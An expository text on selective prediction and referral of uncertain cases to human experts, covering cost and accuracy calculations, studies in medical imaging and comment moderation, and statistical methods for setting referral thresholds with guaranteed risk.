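| Bounded improvement: selective risk of at most 5% | the 50 safer ones and 30 of the others | 5% |
| Bounded abstention: coverage of at least 80% | the 50 safer ones and 30 of the others | 5% |

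A clinic with a 5% limit on average error needs to refer only 20 scans to the doctors, not all 50 that have more than a 5% chance of error, because the safer scans bring down the average. It can keep any 30 of those 50, so a random draw decides which. The cost-based model never needs a random draw, since keeping and referring a borderline case cost the same.

With either of the two bounded models, the clinic doesn't have to say how many doctors' hours a missed disease is worth, but its target still implies how it weighs mistakes against referrals. By keeping some scans with a 10% risk of a mistake and referring others, the clinic acts as if one mistake were as bad as ten referrals.

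The proofs assume that the expected loss of each case is known and that every referral has the same expected loss. The second assumption fails if the expert is more likely to misread some cases than others.

### The expected cost per case

To compare operating points, a clinic can add up what it expects to lose on an average patient:

expected cost per case = error cost × generalized risk + referral cost × referral rate + error cost × share of all cases that the expert gets wrong

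The last term is zero for a perfect expert. If a referral costs 1 and a mistake costs 10, the ten-scan models have these costs:

| Referral rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Model A costs least at 70% referral and model B at 60%. At those rates, both cost less than referring every case. But the cost doesn't fall steadily as referral increases towards those rates, so a clinic that raised the rate in small steps and stopped when costs rose would stop at 10% with model A and stay at 0% with model B.

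Choosing a referral rate often doesn't require knowing exactly how bad a mistake is. For model A, the best rate is zero if a mistake is less bad than one referral, 10% if it is as bad as one to two referrals, 30% for two to four, and 70% for more than four. A clinic that is sure a wrong diagnosis is worse than four extra readings can therefore choose 70% without estimating how much worse.

Ten scans are far too few for a real decision. The 70% referral rate looks best because model A's three most certain diagnoses were right, but three correct diagnoses are compatible with a true error rate of up to 71% on such scans. If the true error rate were above 10%, referring every scan would be cheaper.

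### Scoring a team with a perfect expert

In their work on online comments, Kivlichan and colleagues call the overall accuracy with a perfect moderator "oracle-model collaborative accuracy".

Accuracy is a poor guide for toxic comments, as it is for rare diseases. On the news-site comments used for testing, the ordinary network was 96.3% accurate, but calling every comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a collaborative version of the area under the ROC curve. At each cut-off between "toxic" and "harmless", the moderator corrects any mistakes among the reviewed comments, and they draw the curve from the combined decisions of the network and the moderator.

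They used this to compare two ways of choosing comments for review. Platforms commonly send the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. Sending the most uncertain comments instead gave the team a higher ROC area across the models and review capacities tested, from 0.1% to 20% of comments. On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the training data, switching to uncertainty helped more than any change of network. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes sent moderators the largest share of mistakes, but it never gave the best team ROC area because its own predictions were less accurate.

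Kivlichan and colleagues compute the collaborative area as the ordinary ROC area of the model and moderator together, so it depends on how well the model classifies comments. Traub and colleagues criticize it for ignoring the classifier's own performance, as failure AUROC does, but they describe it as a failure AUROC computed after referral. A more serious limitation is that the measure assumes a perfect moderator. Kivlichan and colleagues leave tests with real moderators to future work.

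### When the expert makes mistakes too

Suppose model A refers 20% of its cases to an expert who is right on 90% of typical cases but only 65% of the most uncertain ones. The model is right on 75% of the cases it keeps, so team accuracy is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 73%

If the clinic referred a random 20% instead, the model would be right on 70% of the kept cases and the expert on 90% of the referred ones:

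0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 74%

Random referral is slightly better here than uncertainty-based referral, even though model A's uncertainty score ranks its mistakes well. The cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the expert. Uncertainty-based referral would beat random referral here only if the expert were right on more than 70% of the uncertain cases.

The general formula is

team accuracy = model accuracy + referral rate × (expert accuracy − model accuracy)

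with both accuracies in the brackets measured on the referred cases. Kivlichan and colleagues' formula is the special case where the expert's accuracy is 1. A clinic that used the expert's average accuracy of 90% would predict a team accuracy of 78%, five points too high.

The formula also changes the rule for referring a single case. Referral is worthwhile if the expert's advantage over the model, multiplied by the cost of a mistake, exceeds the cost of a referral. If a mistake costs as much as ten referrals, the expert must be at least ten percentage points more likely to be right. On model A's two most uncertain scans, the advantage is 15 points, so referral is still narrowly worthwhile.

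*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured this effect with a second language model, Gemma 4 31B-it, as the expert. The first model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, and Gemma answered 87.5% correctly. When Gemma took over the least confident tenth of the answers, combined accuracy rose to 93.4%, so Gemma was about 6.6 points more accurate than the first model on that tenth. When Gemma took over the least confident half, combined accuracy fell to 87.7%, so it was about ten points less accurate than the first model on that half.

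The gain at 10% is eight questions, and a related model trained on the full data lost about one point in a similar test. Even an ideal rule for choosing which questions to refer would have reached only 95.7%, because Gemma was right on 42% of the questions the first model got wrong. With a perfect expert, the curve would have risen to 100%.

### Measuring the effect of referral

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats referral like a medical treatment and measures its effect on the referred cases. If the records contain both the expert's and the model's answer for each referred case, the effect is the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. Multiplying this difference by the referral rate gives the gain in overall accuracy, as in the formula above.

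They tested seven ways of choosing cases for referral on one artificial and four real datasets, each with a human prediction for every case. The table shows results for the best method on three of the real datasets, with the overall gain calculated from the target referral rate:

| Dataset | Referral rate | Expert's advantage on referred cases (points) | Gain in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
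| Everyday pictures | 10% | 26.5 | 2.7 |
| Everyday pictures | 100% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hate speech | 10% | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Hate speech | 100% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 | 4.2 |

On the pictures and the hate-speech data, people were slightly more accurate than the model overall. But referring a tenth of the cases to people raised accuracy more than referring all of them, because people did slightly worse than the model on the other nine tenths.

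The result was different for the fourth real dataset, galaxy photographs. The model classified them more accurately than people did overall, and referring more than 30% of them lowered accuracy. At referral rates of 10% and 20%, people were more accurate than the model on the referred photographs, by 9.6 and 6.8 points. Palomba and colleagues conclude that referral would not improve on full automation here, because neither advantage was significant after a correction for 665 tests. That correction is very strict, so a small benefit at low referral rates remains possible.

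An average effect can also hide differences between patients. On the X-rays, referral raised accuracy for men by up to 26.2 points on the referred cases. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues take this to mean that women did not benefit, but directly testing the difference between men and women would provide better evidence.

A working clinic may not have the model's answers for referred cases. In that case, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the referral threshold. These cases should be about equally difficult, but the model decides those on one side and the expert decides those on the other. If accuracy jumps from 80% on the model's side to 90% on the expert's side, the expert adds about ten percentage points on borderline cases. This assumes that, without referral,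 accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold.

The sign of the jump also shows which way to move the threshold. Referring more cases would raise accuracy if the jump is positive, and referring fewer would if it is negative. On the artificial data, the jump was −36 points when the model kept 20% of cases and +49 points when it kept 60%. It was close to zero at 40% to 50%, where the team was most accurate. A clinic that pays for referrals should refer fewer cases, stopping when the jump equals the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. On the real datasets, most of the estimated jumps were too noisy to guide this decision.

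### Doctors who know that the program deferred

Calculations like these usually combine a model's predictions with answers that people gave independently. They assume people will give the same answers when a program refers a case to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

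The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. They decided whether to treat each patient for each condition. Each clinician first handled three patients without AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw the program's predictions for every condition. The other half saw only some of the predictions, and a message that the program deferred to them in place of the rest. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect score.

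The results below cover only the conditions selected for withholding:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Program defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the increase in unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but not the increase in missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the seven-point gap in accuracy between deferral and no AI was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read "the program defers" as a sign that the condition is absent, even though every clinician in the deferral group had confirmed that the message conveyed no opinion about the patient. Clinicians may also pay more attention to the conditions for which they can see a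 prediction.

Clinicians were right 55% of the time on these conditions, while only about 11% of the program's withheld predictions were correct, so referral could still help. But a simulation based on the clinicians' answers without AI would have assumed they were right 62% of the time, and it would have missed the shift towards undertreatment, which may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

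The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. Experience may also matter, since missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The setting also differs from the eye-screening pipeline, where an expert takes over the whole image and sees no other predictions for it.

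*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a larger Dutch study of 41,469 past breast screening examinations, led by Sarah Verboom. If the AI was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists decided, as in ordinary Dutch screening. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

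The AI decided 38% of the examinations alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for standard double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI's ROC area was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty score separated easier cases from harder ones.

This estimates the value of referral better than a curve that assumes a perfect expert, because it includes the radiologists' real mistakes. But the radiologists read the images between 2003 and 2018, without knowing that an AI's predictions for some of them would be uncertain. If knowing this changes how radiologists read, as it may have for the clinicians in the other study, the results in practice will differ. Verboom recommends a prospective trial.

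Referral can also go from the doctor to the AI. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists had an average ROC area of 83.0% unaided. Replacing their opinion with the AI's when they were uncertain raised it to 84.3%, which was still less than the AI's 85.9% alone. Combining the radiologists' and the AI's opinions did best, at 88.4%.

### Thresholds that miss their target

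A clinic chooses its threshold on labelled validation cases and then applies it to new patients. Even if the new patients are similar, a threshold that exactly meets a 5% error limit on the validation set will, by chance, produce an error rate above 5% in use about half the time. If the clinic tried many thresholds and took the one with the highest coverage that still met the limit, it probably picked one whose error rate on the validation cases was low partly by chance.

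In the thyroid study, the thresholds varied widely within one collection of images. For each of the five folds, Sadib and colleagues set the thresholds on 400 images held out of the test. The system suggested no biopsy when the probability of cancer was below a threshold that ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across folds. The share of images sent to radiologists ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. The suggestions were about as reliable as intended on average, but a hospital that had planned for the lower workload could have sent its radiologists about 70% more images than expected.

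The share of patients who have the disease also matters. Most nodules in the development images were malignant, as were about 95% of those the system recommended for biopsy. Sadib and colleagues calculated that this 95% would fall to 29% if only 5% of all nodules were malignant and the system treated each type of nodule as before. They also applied the same kind of policy to a second collection, where 38% of nodules were malignant. There, 62% of the nodules recommended for biopsy were malignant, and the system sent 63% of the images to radiologists instead of about 31%.

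Referral curves drawn on shifted data don't show this problem. Band and colleagues describe an eye-screening pipeline with a fixed threshold, but they draw their curves by referring the most uncertain share of each test set, so the threshold for the Indian scans comes from the Indian scores. A clinic using a threshold set in America would operate at a different point on the curve, and it would not know in advance which one.

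Risk-control methods deal with the problem of chance. Jürgens and colleagues use one called selection with guaranteed risk for their molecule-identification programs:

1. Choose a maximum selective risk and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, for example 5% for each.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the labelled cases it keeps and the mistakes among them, and compute an upper limit on the true selective risk.
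3. Raise the limits to allow for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, use the one with the highest coverage.

The guarantee reduces coverage somewhat. If a threshold keeps 800 scans with 40 mistakes, the observed risk is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 6.5%, so the threshold fails. A threshold that keeps 700 scans passes only if it has at most 25 mistakes, or 3.6%. These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance, and the third step makes the requirement stricter.

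The guarantee assumes the labelled cases and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning shuffling them together would not change any of the probabilities. A new camera, a different hospital or a change in the share of patients who are ill can break this assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average over all kept cases, so the error rate for one group of patients may be much higher than the limit. It does not cover the expert's mistakes.

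Once the system is in use, a clinic can track the referral rate without labels. In the thyroid study, far fewer images from the second collection passed the uncertainty threshold than intended, which would have been an early warning. But a stable referral rate doesn't guarantee that the model is still accurate. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the Indian eye scans tended to have lower uncertainty scores than the American ones, so the referral rate could have fallen while the error rate rose. To detect this, the clinic needs doctors to re-read a random sample of the scans that the model kept, and it should budget for their time.
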